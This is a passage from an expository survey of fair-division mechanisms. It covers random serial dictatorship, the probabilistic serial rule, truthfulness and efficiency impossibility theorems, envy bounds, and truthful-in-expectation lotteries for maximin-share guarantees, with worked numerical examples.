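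(1/n) · [1 + s(qᵢ, g) − average of s(qⱼ, g) over the other agents j].

The shares of each good add up to 1, because every score raises one agent's share by as much as it lowers the others' combined shares. Agent i's report affects only her own score, and reporting honestly maximises that score's value to her. She also values her own score at least as highly as anyone else's, so she envies nobody.

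The quadratic score, for example, is 1 minus half the sum of squared errors. Ma and colleagues use an even simpler score, in which each agent nominates her n − 1 favourite goods and scores 1 on those and 0 on the others. With two agents, each nominates one good. The table shows what the mechanisms achieve with two agents and two goods. Apart from the two numbers in the third row, both agents get the same value:

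| Values of a and b | Maximum product, if honest | Equal division | Partial allocation | Quadratic score | Nominations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 1 and 1, 99 | 99 | 50 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99 |
| 60, 40 and 40, 60 | 60 | 50 | 36 | 52 | 60 |
| 99, 1 and 51, 49 | 97.1 and 50 | 50 | 48.5 | 61.5 | 50 |
| 50, 50 and 50, 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

Nominations work well when the agents have different favourites. In the third row, however, both nominate a, and the quadratic score can reflect how much more agent 1 cares about it, while the nomination rule cannot. But neither rule is a dictatorship, so by Schummer's theorem neither can always be efficient.

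Competitive scoring rules do less well with many agents. An agent's score can exceed the others' average by at most 1, so she never gets more than 2/n of any good. Bu and Tao note that the allocations stay close to equal division. Suppose there are ten agents and ten goods, and each agent values a different good at 91 and the other nine at 1 each. Equal division gives everyone 10, and no competitive scoring rule can give anyone more than 20. Partial allocation gives everyone about 90, because removing an agent would free up only a good that the others hardly want.

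## Choosing the dictator by lottery

A share of a divisible good can also be treated as a probability of receiving an indivisible one. If two heirs are each entitled to half of a painting, the organiser can toss a coin for it, and an heir who judges lotteries by their expected value is as happy with the coin toss as with the half share. Lotteries therefore let an organiser treat people alike even when they want the same item, whereas a deterministic mechanism can do so only by giving the item to no one.

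### Two standards of truthfulness

A mechanism is truthful for every draw if an agent who knew the result of the draw in advance would still have no reason to lie. Such a mechanism is a random choice among deterministic truthful mechanisms. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if honest reporting maximises an agent's expected value, whatever the others report.

The two standards differ even with one agent and three items. Suppose the organiser gives her the item she ranks first with probability 60% and the item she ranks second with probability 40%. Honesty is best in expectation, because any other ranking would shift probability from an item she likes more to one she likes less. But if she knew the draw would give her the second item on her list, she would rank her favourite second.

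No other way of running this lottery removes the problem. A deterministic truthful mechanism gives her the best item on a fixed menu. She never gets her third choice, so every menu must contain at least two items, and she gets her second choice only when the menu consists of her second and third choices. For this to happen 40% of the time whatever her ranking, each of the three possible pairs would have to be the menu 40% of the time, which is impossible because the total would be 120%. If she were instead to get her second choice one third of the time, the organiser could draw a pair at random and let her choose from it, which is truthful for every draw.

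Truthfulness for every draw is the safer standard because it doesn't depend on agents' attitudes to risk or on their not knowing the draw when they report. Truthfulness in expectation allows more mechanisms. If agents report only rankings, researchers usually require honesty to maximise expected value for every set of values that fits the ranking. This means that, for every k, honesty gives an agent at least as high a chance of getting one of her k favourite items as any lie would. One lottery dominates another for an agent if her chance of getting one of her k favourite items is at least as high for every k and higher for some k.

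### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

Lotteries help little when a group must choose one outcome for everybody. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) describes two lotteries that are truthful when voters submit strict rankings. One draws a ballot at random and selects the outcome ranked first on it. The other draws two outcomes at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every truthful lottery is a mixture of schemes in which either only one voter's ballot matters or only two outcomes can win.

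When the organiser draws two outcomes, the winner can be one that every voter likes less than some other outcome. If all voters rank a above b and b above c, and the organiser draws b and c, then b wins although everybody prefers a. With at least three outcomes, a truthful lottery that never selects such an outcome must be a random dictatorship, which draws a voter with probabilities fixed in advance and selects her favourite. If the lottery also treats all voters alike, each has the same chance of being drawn.

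Drawing a dictator by lottery can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose one voter values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, while another values them at 0, 9 and 10. If each is equally likely to be dictator, each has an expected value of 5, but both would get 9 if the group chose b. In a second corollary, Gibbard proved that a truthful lottery that never misses such an improvement must have the same dictator every time.

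Random dictatorship also gives lone dissenters a chance of winning. If 99 of 100 voters agree on a favourite, the remaining voter's favourite still wins 1% of the time, even if everyone else ranks it last. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies rules that have to be truthful only for some voters. One of his rules always selects an outcome if all but at most k voters rank it first. If there is no such outcome, the rule draws a ballot at random. It is truthful for voters if the gap in value between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last.

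In an example with ten voters and k = 1, eight voters rank b first, one ranks c first, and the last prefers a to b and b to c. If the last voter votes for b, b is certain to win, so she gives up a 10% chance of a to eliminate a 10% chance of c. She benefits only if b's value to her is closer to a's than to c's.

Allocation offers more room, because a dictator who cares only about her own item leaves the rest of the decision to others.

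### Drawing the order of choice

In a random serial dictatorship, also called random priority, the organiser draws an order of the agents, with all orders equally likely. The agents then choose one item each in that order until the agents or the items run out. Amsterdam assigns students to secondary schools this way, using submitted rankings, as Basteck (2025) notes in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*.

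The mechanism is truthful whatever order the lottery draws. An agent's report does not affect the order, and in any fixed order she does best by ranking the items honestly.

It also treats equals equally, meaning that agents who submit the same ranking have the same chance of each item. If agents 1 and 2 submit the same ranking, swapping their positions in any picking order gives each the item the other had and leaves everyone else's item unchanged. The two orders are equally likely, so pairing every order with its swapped version shows that the two agents have identical chances.

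Every order leads to a Pareto-efficient allocation. Conversely, every efficient allocation has some chance of occurring, as Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) show in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*. In an efficient allocation, at least one agent has her favourite item. Otherwise, either somebody's favourite would be unused, or some agents could all gain by passing their items around a circle. An agent who has her favourite can go first in the order, and repeating the argument for the remaining agents and items gives the rest of the order.

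### Random ownership gives the same lottery

An organiser could instead hand out the items at random and let the agents trade through top trading cycles. Take the three students from earlier, who ranked the rooms c, b, a; c, a, b; and b, c, a. There are six orders of choice and six ways to hand out the rooms:

| Final rooms of agents 1, 2, 3 | Orders of choice that produce them | Starting rooms of agents 1, 2, 3 that produce them |
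|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 3-1-2 | b-a-c, c-a-b, c-b-a |
| a, c, b | 2-3-1, 3-2-1 | a-b-c, a-c-b |
| b, c, a | 2-1-3 | b-c-a |

Both procedures produce the same three final allocations, with the same probabilities of a half, a third and a sixth. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1998 that the two procedures' probabilities match for any strict rankings when there are as many items as agents. Donald Knuth had proved this independently in 1996. Their proofs pair each way of handing out the items with its own order of choice that leads to the same final allocation.

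Sophie Bade later showed that randomly assigning the roles in any deterministic mechanism that is truthful, efficient and non-bossy also produces random serial dictatorship. Including heirs and brokers therefore makes no difference when roles are assigned this way. The procedures can still differ in practice. *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which random serial dictatorship outperformed trading from random endowments.

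### Gains that the draw misses

Every allocation that random serial dictatorship can produce is efficient, but the lottery as a whole may not be. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) identified this problem. In its example, which Manea (2009) also discusses, four agents share four items. Agents 1 and 2 rank them a, b, c, d, while agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c.

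The first two agents to choose always take a and b. Agent 1 gets a if she chooses first (probability 1/4) or second after agent 3 or 4 (probability 1/6), for a total of 5/12. She gets b only if she chooses second after agent 2, which has probability 1/12. The same reasoning applies to c and d in the last two turns.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2, random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
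| Agents 3 and 4, random serial dictatorship | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Agents 1 and 2, alternative | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agents 3 and 4, alternative | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

All four agents prefer the alternative, whatever values they place on the objects, as long as those values match their rankings. Agents 1 and 2 swap their chances of b for chances of a, and their chances of d for chances of c, while agents 3 and 4 do the reverse. The organiser can carry it out with two coin tosses, one to decide which of agents 1 and 2 gets a and which gets c, and another to decide which of agents 3 and 4 gets b and which gets d.

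Agents can't realize this gain by trading after the draw. If agents 1 and 2 choose first, in that order, agent 2 takes b and can't trade it for a, because agent 1 holds a and likes it best. If agents 3 and 4 choose first, agent 4 takes a and can't trade it for b, because agent 3 holds b and likes it best. Agents 2 and 4 would willingly swap these items, but they hold them in different draws, so they could only agree to exchange their chances of getting them before the draw.

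Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a lottery ordinally efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for every agent by this comparison and better for some.

### The probabilistic serial rule

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's solution, the probabilistic serial rule, treats each item as a cake made of probability. All agents eat at the same speed, one item per hour, and each eats her favourite of the items not yet finished. After an hour, the share of each item that an agent has eaten is her chance of receiving it.

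In the example, agents 1 and 2 share item a, while agents 3 and 4 share item b. Both items run out after half an hour, and the pairs move on to c and d. The resulting shares are the alternative in the table. The organiser can always turn such shares into a lottery over complete allocations, thanks to a theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann on tables whose rows and columns all add up to 1.

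Nobody envies anyone else's chances, because each agent spends the whole hour eating her favorite available item. The rule is also ordinally efficient. If it were not, some agents could all gain by trading shares in a circle. Each would receive a share of an item she prefers to the one she gives up, so the item she receives must have run out before she started eating the one she gives up. Every item in the circle would then have run out before the next, and the last before the first, which is impossible.

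However, an agent may gain by starting on her second choice if it is in greater demand. Suppose three agents have these rankings:

- Agent 1: a, b, c, which she values at 10, 9 and 0
- Agent 2: a, b, c
- Agent 3: b, c, a

If everyone is honest, agents 1 and 2 finish a after half an hour, and all three then share the remaining half of b. Agent 1 ends up with a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/6 chance of b, worth 6.5. If she claims to like b best, she and agent 3 finish b after half an hour, when half of a is left. Agent 3 moves on to c, so only agents 1 and 2 share the rest of a. Agent 1 now has a 1/4 chance of a and a 1/2 chance of b, worth 7.

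The lie reduces her chance of getting her favourite from 1/2 to 1/4, so it would not benefit her if she valued *a* much more than *b*. The probabilistic serial rule satisfies a weaker standard, defined in *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (2014), under which no lie gives an agent a lottery that dominates the one she gets by being honest. This standard offers little protection against lying if the organiser cannot rule out values like 10, 9 and 0.

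### Two impossibility theorems

The conflict between truthfulness and efficiency before the draw is general. Two theorems describe it for n agents who divide n items, one each:

- Zhou proved in 1990 that for n ≥ 3, no mechanism is truthful in expectation, ex ante efficient and treats equals equally. Agents report values in this theorem, and a lottery is ex ante efficient if no other lottery gives somebody a higher expected value and nobody a lower one.
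- Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that for n ≥ 4, no mechanism is truthful, ordinally efficient and treats equals equally. Here agents report strict rankings, and honesty must be best for all values that fit them.

Ex ante efficiency is the stronger condition because it accounts for how much agents care. Suppose three agents all rank the items a, b, c. Agent 1 values them at 10, 9 and 0, and the others value them at 10, 1 and 0. Random serial dictatorship gives everyone a one-third chance of each item, worth about 6.3 to agent 1 and 3.7 to each of the others. If agent 1 got b for certain and the others tossed a coin for a, the expected value would rise to 9 for agent 1 and 5 for each of the others. The original lottery is ordinally efficient, since no one can identify an improvement from the rankings alone, but not ex ante efficient.

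With three agents, random serial dictatorship is always ordinally efficient, so the second theorem requires at least four. That theorem is also related to Gibbard's, because random serial dictatorship extends random dictatorship to agents who are indifferent between many allocations. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both truthful and efficient in this ordinal sense.

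### Is random serial dictatorship the only option?

An organiser who requires efficiency only after the draw can have all three properties, and for a long time random serial dictatorship was the only known way to get them. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that it is the only way for three agents and three items. Attempts to prove the case of four agents and four items by hand failed, and researchers settled it with computers.

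The general answer turned out to be no. Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, constructed other mechanisms that are truthful, efficient after the draw and treat equals equally. Their construction works whenever there are at least five agents and at least five items. Ben Zaquen and Holzman then worked out every remaining case, assuming that each agent receives at most one item and prefers any item to nothing:

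| Agents | Items (at least two) | Do the three properties leave only random serial dictatorship? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Any number | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Any other number | No |
| 5 or more | Any number | No |

With four agents and two items, one of the alternatives differs from random serial dictatorship only when two agents prefer a and two prefer b. In that case, random serial dictatorship gives both items to agents with the same ranking a third of the time, because that is how often two such agents come first. Under the alternative, the organiser tosses a coin within each pair, so that one of the agents who prefer a gets a and one of those who prefer b gets b.

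When the agents split two against two, each now has a 1/2 chance of her favourite. Under random serial dictatorship, she had a 5/12 chance of her favourite and a 1/12 chance of the other item. Everyone is therefore better off when the split is even, and no one is worse off in any other case. The mechanism is still truthful. An agent in one of the pairs who switched sides would reduce her chance of her favourite to 1/6. An agent who could create an even split by lying would join the pair that can only get the item she likes less. Neither lie changes her overall chance of getting something, which is always 1/2.

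Basteck and Ehlers show that such improvements are harder to find when every agent must receive an item. In that case, no truthful mechanism can dominate random serial dictatorship if it is also boundedly invariant, meaning that when an agent reorders the items below some item on her list, nobody's chance of getting that item changes. They left open whether random serial dictatorship is the only mechanism that satisfies this condition and the other three. Ben Zaquen and Holzman proved that it is not, and that in sufficiently large markets other mechanisms remain even after adding a form of non-bossiness and one further condition.

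### Conditions that do single it out

Basteck strengthens truthfulness to a condition called probabilistic monotonicity. If the agents' rankings change without anyone moving a new item above the one she gets in a particular allocation, the probability of that allocation must not fall. Basteck proves that random serial dictatorship is the only mechanism that meets this condition, is efficient after the draw and treats equals equally. The theorem covers any number of agents and items, including items with several copies, such as places at a school.

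The coin-toss mechanism for two items fails the condition. When agents 1, 2 and 3 prefer a and agent 4 prefers b, the mechanism uses random serial dictatorship, so with probability 1/12 agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and the others get nothing. If agent 3 switches to preferring b, this allocation is no worse in anyone's ranking, but its probability falls to zero.

With as many items as agents, the proof runs roughly as follows:

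1. Suppose that another mechanism with the three properties gives some allocation a different probability. Both mechanisms give inefficient allocations a probability of zero, so this one is efficient, and some order of choice produces it. Let z be the item that the last agent in that order gets. All the others prefer their own items to z.
2. Move z to the bottom of the other agents' rankings. No item moves above or below anyone's own, so by monotonicity, the allocation keeps its probability under both mechanisms.
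3. Either the last agent's ranking can be changed to match in the same way, or she gets z in every allocation on which the mechanisms still disagree. Repeat the argument with the next item. The rankings of the agents whose items are still in doubt become more and more alike.
4. Eventually these agents all have the same ranking. Equal treatment then requires each mechanism to give all the disputed allocations the same probability. Since the probabilities must add up to 1 under both mechanisms, they cannot differ after all.

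Basteck also notes a close connection to Gibbard's theorem. When voters have strict rankings of all outcomes, probabilistic monotonicity is equivalent to truthfulness. In allocation, it is stronger than truthfulness because it also rules out a form of bossiness.

*The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair* (Pycia and Troyan, 2024) instead requires obvious strategy-proofness, so that agents need not reason about what others might do. It proves that, with equal numbers of agents and items, a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric only if it gives each allocation the same probability that random serial dictatorship does. Symmetry here means that exchanging any two agents' roles makes no difference, which is a stronger condition than equal treatment of equals. The theorem is a reason to have people choose in person, since the version with submitted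 rankings is not obviously strategy-proof.

### Items that nobody takes

The results change again if agents may refuse items, as when a family prefers a private school to some of the public ones. Random serial dictatorship can then leave an item unused in some draws and an agent who would accept it with nothing in others. Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, give an example with four agents and three items:

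| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | c |
| Agent 2 | b | c |
| Agents 3 and 4 | b | a |

No agent accepts more than two items. If agents 1 and 2 choose first, they take a and b, and c remains unused because agents 3 and 4 do not want it. This happens in 4 of the 24 orders, so c is unused with probability 1/6. In 4 other orders, such as 4-3-2-1, the two items agent 1 accepts, a and c, are already taken when agent 1 chooses, so agent 1 gets nothing with probability 1/6.

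Basteck and Ehlers prove that this much waste is unavoidable. Every mechanism that is truthful, efficient after the draw and treats equals equally must sometimes leave both an item and an agent who would accept it unassigned with probability at least 1/6 each. With three items or four agents, random serial dictatorship never exceeds 1/6. A second measure of waste is how much of an item's unused probability the organiser could pass on to all the agents who would accept it. The unavoidable waste on this measure is 1/4, and random serial dictatorship achieves that minimum for three items. Running deferred acceptance with random priorities can reduce waste on the first measure, but gives up efficiency after the draw.

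### How much envy remains

Random serial dictatorship gives everyone the same chance of each position, but this does not guarantee that no agent will envy another before the draw. An agent who envied another's chances of getting certain items could not gain all of those chances by copying his report, because the two would then compete for the same items and share the chances he had before.

*Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three agents who rank the items a, b, c; b, a, c; and a, c, b. Across the six possible orders of choosing, agent 1 gets a in three, b in one and c in two, while agent 2 gets b in five and c in one. If agent 1 values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, her own chances are worth 6.5 to her on average, and agent 2's would be worth 7.5. As her value for b approaches her value for a, the ratio of the second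 average to the first approaches 5/4.

The ratio never exceeds 2. Take any order in which agent 1 comes before agent 2, and pair it with the order in which they swap positions. In the first order, agent 1 gets an item she likes at least as much as agent 2's. In the second, agent 2 takes her earlier position and chooses from the same items she chose from, so again he gets nothing she likes better than the item she picked then. Over the two orders, his items are therefore worth at most twice as much to her as her own.

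Connor and colleagues prove that the exact limit is √2, or about 1.41, which matches examples other researchers had found. The result holds for any number of agents who each receive at most one item and attach non-negative values to the items. Basteck and Ehlers (2021), in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, prove that a truthful mechanism must allow some envy before the draw if it always gives everyone their favourite item when all the favourites are different. Giving each agent an equal chance of every item, for example, is truthful and free of envy before the draw, but it does not guarantee everyone their favourite item in that case.

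When agents with additive valuations can receive several items, the organiser can repeat the draw in every round, and the limit is still √2. Using the same random order in every round raises the limit to somewhere between 1.5 and 1.71. Neither procedure is truthful, even in expectation, for the same reason that ordinary round-robin isn't.

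## Lotteries that are truthful on average and fair in every outcome

To divide many items, an organiser can first use a truthful rule to turn the agents' reports into the probability that each agent receives each item. The organiser then finds a lottery that matches these probabilities and produces only fair allocations. These mechanisms are truthful in expectation, and they offer guarantees that no deterministic truthful mechanism can match, even with two agents.

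### Why only the chances affect incentives

If agent i has an additive valuation and receives each item g with probability xᵢ(g), her expected value is the sum of xᵢ(g) · vᵢ(g) over all items, regardless of which items she receives together.

Suppose two heirs both have a 50% chance of getting each of ten identical chairs. The organiser could toss one coin for all ten, toss a separate coin for each chair, or randomly assign five chairs to each heir. Each heir gets five chairs on average under all three methods, but only the third guarantees five. The organiser can therefore choose the lottery with the fairest outcomes without changing anyone's expected share.

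She can even use the reported values to pick it. A lie may then change which bundles are possible, but it can raise the liar's expected value only by changing the liar's chances, and the rule in the first step already ensures that lying gives no better chances than honesty.

This separation depends on additivity. A half chance of the left shoe and a half chance of the right one could mean either a half chance of the pair or a single shoe for certain, and few people value these equally.

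### Cutting a cake and shuffling the pieces

Elchanan Mossel and Omer Tamuz applied truthfulness in expectation to cake-cutting in 2010. Their organiser divides the cake into n pieces so that, according to the reports, every agent values every piece at exactly 1/n of the whole. She then hands out the pieces at random. If densities are piecewise constant, she can make this division by cutting every segment into n equal parts and putting one part in each piece.

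An honest agent gets exactly her proportional share, 1/n, in every outcome and envies nobody. If she lies, she gets a random piece from a different division, but the pieces still add up to the whole cake, so she also gets 1/n on average.

In the earlier example with densities of 1.8 and 0.2, agent 1 could raise her value from 0.5 to 0.9 by claiming to like all of the cake equally. If the organiser assigns the pieces at random, the same lie gets her 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, an average of 0.5.

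Whole items rarely allow such an exact division, so most of the work on indivisible items concerns the second step.

### Two agents and a coin toss

For two agents, Bu and Tao give each a half chance of every item, and realise these chances with EF1 allocations. The organiser splits the items into two bundles such that the allocation is EF1 whichever agent gets which bundle, then tosses a coin. Maria Kyropoulou and colleagues had shown that such a split always exists. One way to find it uses only rankings:

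1. Pair the items along each agent's ranking, her first with her second, her third with her fourth, and so on. If the number of items is odd, add a worthless one.
2. Draw a line between the items in each pair. Every item now has one line from each agent, so the lines form closed loops with an even number of items.
3. Go round each loop and put the items alternately into the two bundles.

Each bundle then contains one item from each of an agent's pairs. Whichever bundle she gets, she values her item from each pair at least as much as the other agent's item from the next pair. Removing the other agent's item from the first pair therefore ends her envy.

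In the first round-robin example, agent 1 valued items a to d at 10, 9, 2 and 1, and agent 2 valued them at 1, 10, 8 and 5. Agent 1's pairs are a–b and c–d, and agent 2's are b–c and d–a. The lines form one loop, so the bundles are a with c and b with d. If agent 1 gets a and c, the agents' values are 12 and 15. If agent 1 gets b and d, their values are 10 and 9, and both would rather swap. Both allocations are EF1, but the coin is equally likely to produce either one, even though the agents prefer different bundles.

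### Three agents

Equal chances do not always work for three agents. Bu and Tao give an example with four items:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that a lottery gave everyone a one-third chance of each item and produced only EF1 allocations.

1. Agent 1 must always get at least one of a, c and d. Otherwise she would have at most b, worth 1, and another agent would have at least two of those three items. After the removal of one, that agent would still have something worth at least 2 to her.
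2. Three items at a one-third chance each come to one item on average. Since agent 1 never gets fewer than one of a, c and d, she never gets more. By the same argument, agent 2 always gets exactly one of b, c and d, and agent 3 exactly one of a, b and c.
3. A third of the time, agent 3 gets c, and so neither a nor b. If she also got d, agent 1 would have no item worth more than 2 to her except those in agent 3's bundle. Agent 1 would have at most a and b, worth 3, and would still see an item worth 4 after a removal. So d goes to agent 1 or 2. The example treats these two alike, so say agent 1 gets it.
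4. Agent 1 then cannot have a, so agent 2 gets it. Agent 2 also needs one of b, c and d, and only b is left. But agent 3 values a and b at 4 each and has only c, worth 2 to her, so removing one of them does not end her envy.

Bu and Tao therefore use different chances for three agents. The organiser divides the items into groups of three, following the order of agent 3's ranking, and agent 3 has a one-third chance of getting each item. If agents 1 and 2 have different favourites in a group, each has a two-thirds chance of getting their own favourite, no chance of getting the other's, and a one-third chance of getting the remaining item. If they share a favourite, each has a one-third chance of getting each item in the group.

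Agent 3's report does not affect her own chances. When agent 1 names an item other than agent 2's favourite, her probability of getting that item rises by 1/3 and her probability of getting agent 2's favourite falls by 1/3. She benefits most if she names her true favourite, and does not benefit if that is also agent 2's favourite. The organiser has to break ties in favour of the other agent.

In every allocation the resulting lottery can produce, no agent would envy another after adding one item to her own bundle and removing one from the other's. This is weaker than EF1, and the four-item example shows that these probabilities cannot always be achieved using only EF1 allocations either. Bu and Tao left open whether any truthful lottery can guarantee EF1 in every outcome for three agents.

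For n agents, the organiser divides the items into n piles that each agent considers equal in value, which requires cutting at most n(n − 1) items. She then puts the cut items back together, adds at most n − 1 of them to each pile, and hands out the piles at random, again giving each agent an equal chance of getting any pile. Envy disappears if an agent may add (n − 1)² items and remove n − 1. With ten agents, that means adding 81 and removing 9, which is a weak guarantee when there are only a hundred items. But the numbers stay the same if there are a million items, whereas no fixed numbers work for deterministic truthful mechanisms.

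### What equal chances can guarantee

Bu and Tao also show that a lottery that gives all n agents an equal chance of each item can guarantee everyone at least 1/n of her maximin share (MMS) in every outcome. The organiser divides each agent's ranking into blocks of n items and designs the lottery so that every agent always gets exactly one item from each of her blocks.

An agent's MMS is at most the total value of her nth favourite item and everything she ranks below it, because however the items are split into n bundles, at least one bundle contains none of her n − 1 favourites. The item she gets from a block is worth at least as much to her as the last item in that block and every item in the next. Summing these comparisons over all the blocks shows that her bundle is worth at least 1/n of the total value of the items from her nth favourite down.

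Equal chances cannot do better, as Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, prove with an example. For three agents, it looks like this:

| | a and b | c, d and e |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0 each | 1 each |

Everyone's MMS is 1. If agent 1 has a one-third chance of getting each of a and b, she gets neither at least a third of the time. Agents 2 and 3 each need one of the other items, so she then gets at most one of those, worth a third of her MMS. With n agents, the same construction leaves her with 1/n of her MMS. The argument applies to any rule under which some agent never has more than a 1/n chance of any item, which includes Bu and Tao's rule for three agents. A better guarantee requires chances that depend on everybody's reports, so that agent 1 gets a and b more often when nobody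 else wants them.

### Rotating the picking order

Babaioff and colleagues produce such chances with a serial-quota mechanism in which every agent except the last picks one item and the last takes the rest. The organiser fixes an order of the n agents and draws one of its n rotations at random. With three agents, the rotations are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2.

This lottery is truthful for every draw, so no agent can gain on average by lying. It also gives each agent at least her proportional share on average. When she picks kth, she gets an item at least as good as her kth favourite, and when she picks last, she gets all but at most n − 1 of the items. Her total over the n rotations is therefore at least her value for all the items, and her average is at least 1/n of that value.

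The outcomes are often terrible because an agent who picks early leaves with only one item. Babaioff and colleagues therefore keep the same probabilities but use a different lottery.

In the four-item example with two agents, agent 1 picks a if she goes first, and agent 2 gets b, c and d. If agent 2 goes first, he picks b, and agent 1 gets a, c and d. So agent 1 always gets a, agent 2 always gets b, and each has a half chance of c and of d. The new lottery gives each agent their favourite and tosses a coin to decide who gets c and who gets d:

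| | Agent 1's possible values | Agent 2's possible values | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating order as drawn | 10 or 13 | 23 or 10 | 11.5 and 16.5 |
| Same chances, new lottery | 12 or 11 | 15 or 18 | 11.5 and 16.5 |
| Equal chances, EF1 split | 12 or 10 | 15 or 9 | 11 and 12 |

For two agents, this method guarantees 2/3 of the TPS, and so 2/3 of the MMS. If the agents have different favourites, the organiser splits the remaining items so that neither agent sees a difference of more than one item between the halves. If they have the same favourite, each has a half chance of everything, and the organiser needs two bundles that are both good enough for both agents. She asks each agent whether the favourite alone is worth 2/3 of her target:

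- If both agree that it is, one bundle is the favourite and the other is everything else.
- If neither does, an even split of the kind used for EF1 is good enough.
- If only agent 1 does, the organiser goes through agent 1's ranking in groups of three. She moves agent 2's preferred item from each group into the first bundle, until agent 2 values that bundle at between 2/3 and 4/3 of his target. Agent 1 accepts this bundle because it contains the favourite. She also accepts the other, because it keeps at least two thirds of the value of everything except the favourite.

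The answers to these questions affect the bundles but not the chances, so no answer can raise an agent's expected value. Even an organiser who knows the valuations cannot guarantee more than 2/3 of the TPS, as the case of three equally good items showed.

### Why rankings alone are not enough

For n agents, Babaioff and colleagues guarantee

1 / (Hₙ₋₁ + 2)

of the TPS, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. This sum grows very slowly. The guarantee is about 21% for ten agents and 14% for a hundred, compared with 10% and 1% for equal chances.

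The sum comes from how the organiser redistributes the items left after everyone has picked one. When an agent picks kth in some rotation, the items remaining after the first k − 1 picks are worth at least n − k + 1 times her MMS. She would reach her MMS if she kept her own pick, which is the best available, and received a share of 1/(n − k + 1) of each leftover item. Across all the agents, these shares add up to 1/n + … + 1/2 + 1 = Hₙ, but each item can only be given out once, so the organiser divides all the shares by Hₙ. Matching the chances exactly and turning shares into whole items lowers the guarantee a little further.

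The mechanism uses only the agents' rankings. In 2016 Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis proved that no method with this restriction can guarantee more than 1/Hₙ of the MMS, even if everybody is honest. Suppose all agents submit the same ranking of a very large number of items. Number the agents by the position of the best item each receives, so that agent k gets none of the top k − 1. The organiser cannot rule out that agent k values each of those k − 1 items at 1 and all the others equally, at n − k + 1 in total. Her MMS is then about 1, and to get a fraction α of it she needs a share of α/(n − k + 1) of the other items. The agents' shares add up to α · Hₙ and cannot exceed the whole, so α can be at most about 1/Hₙ.

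A lottery with a constant guarantee therefore has to use the agents' values. Babaioff and colleagues made some progress by asking each agent how many of her n favourite items fall short of a certain fraction of her target. If the organiser already knew these numbers, a truthful lottery could guarantee each agent 1/4 of her target. When agents report the numbers themselves, the guarantee is proportional to 1/log log n, which shrinks extremely slowly as n grows, and a lie can raise an agent's expected value by a tiny fraction. Babaioff and colleagues conjectured that an exactly truthful lottery could guarantee a constant fraction.

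### A constant guarantee from nominations

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues proved the conjecture with a guarantee of 1/6 of the TPS for any number of agents. They take the nomination rule for divisible goods, in which each agent nominates her n − 1 favourites, and read its shares as probabilities. Let bᵢ(g) be 1 if agent i nominates item g and 0 if not. Her chance of getting it is

xᵢ(g) = 1/n + bᵢ(g)/n − (other agents who nominate g) / (n(n − 1)).

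Everyone starts with an equal chance, gains by nominating the item, and loses a little for each rival who does the same. With two or three agents, the chances are:

| Agents who nominate the item | Two agents: each nominator | Two agents: each other agent | Three agents: each nominator | Three agents: each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1/2 | – | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 0 |
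| 3 | – | – | 1/3 | – |

The rule is truthful in expectation and envy-free before the draw for the same reasons as other competitive scoring rules. If agent i nominates the set of items Tᵢ, her report changes her expected value only through the term vᵢ(Tᵢ)/n, which is largest when she nominates her true favourites. Her value for her own chances exceeds her value for agent j's by (vᵢ(Tᵢ) − vᵢ(Tⱼ))/(n − 1), which is never negative when she nominates those favourites.

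For two agents, the chances are the same as with a rotating order. In the three-agent example where equal chances failed, agents 1 and 2 nominate c and d, and agent 3 nominates a and b. Agents 1 and 2 each have a half chance of c and of d, so the organiser can toss a coin to decide who gets which. Agent 3 has a two-thirds chance of a and of b. The organiser can give her both a third of the time, and otherwise give her one and agent 1 or 2 the other. All these allocations are EF1. Agents 1 and 2 each get an average value of 4.5 and agent 3 gets 5.3, compared with 3.7 for everybody under equal chances.

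The rule also fixes the example where agent 1 could end up with a third of her MMS. Only she nominates a and b, so she has a two-thirds chance of getting each. These chances add up to more than 1, so the organiser can make sure that she always gets at least one of the two.

### Turning the chances into bundles

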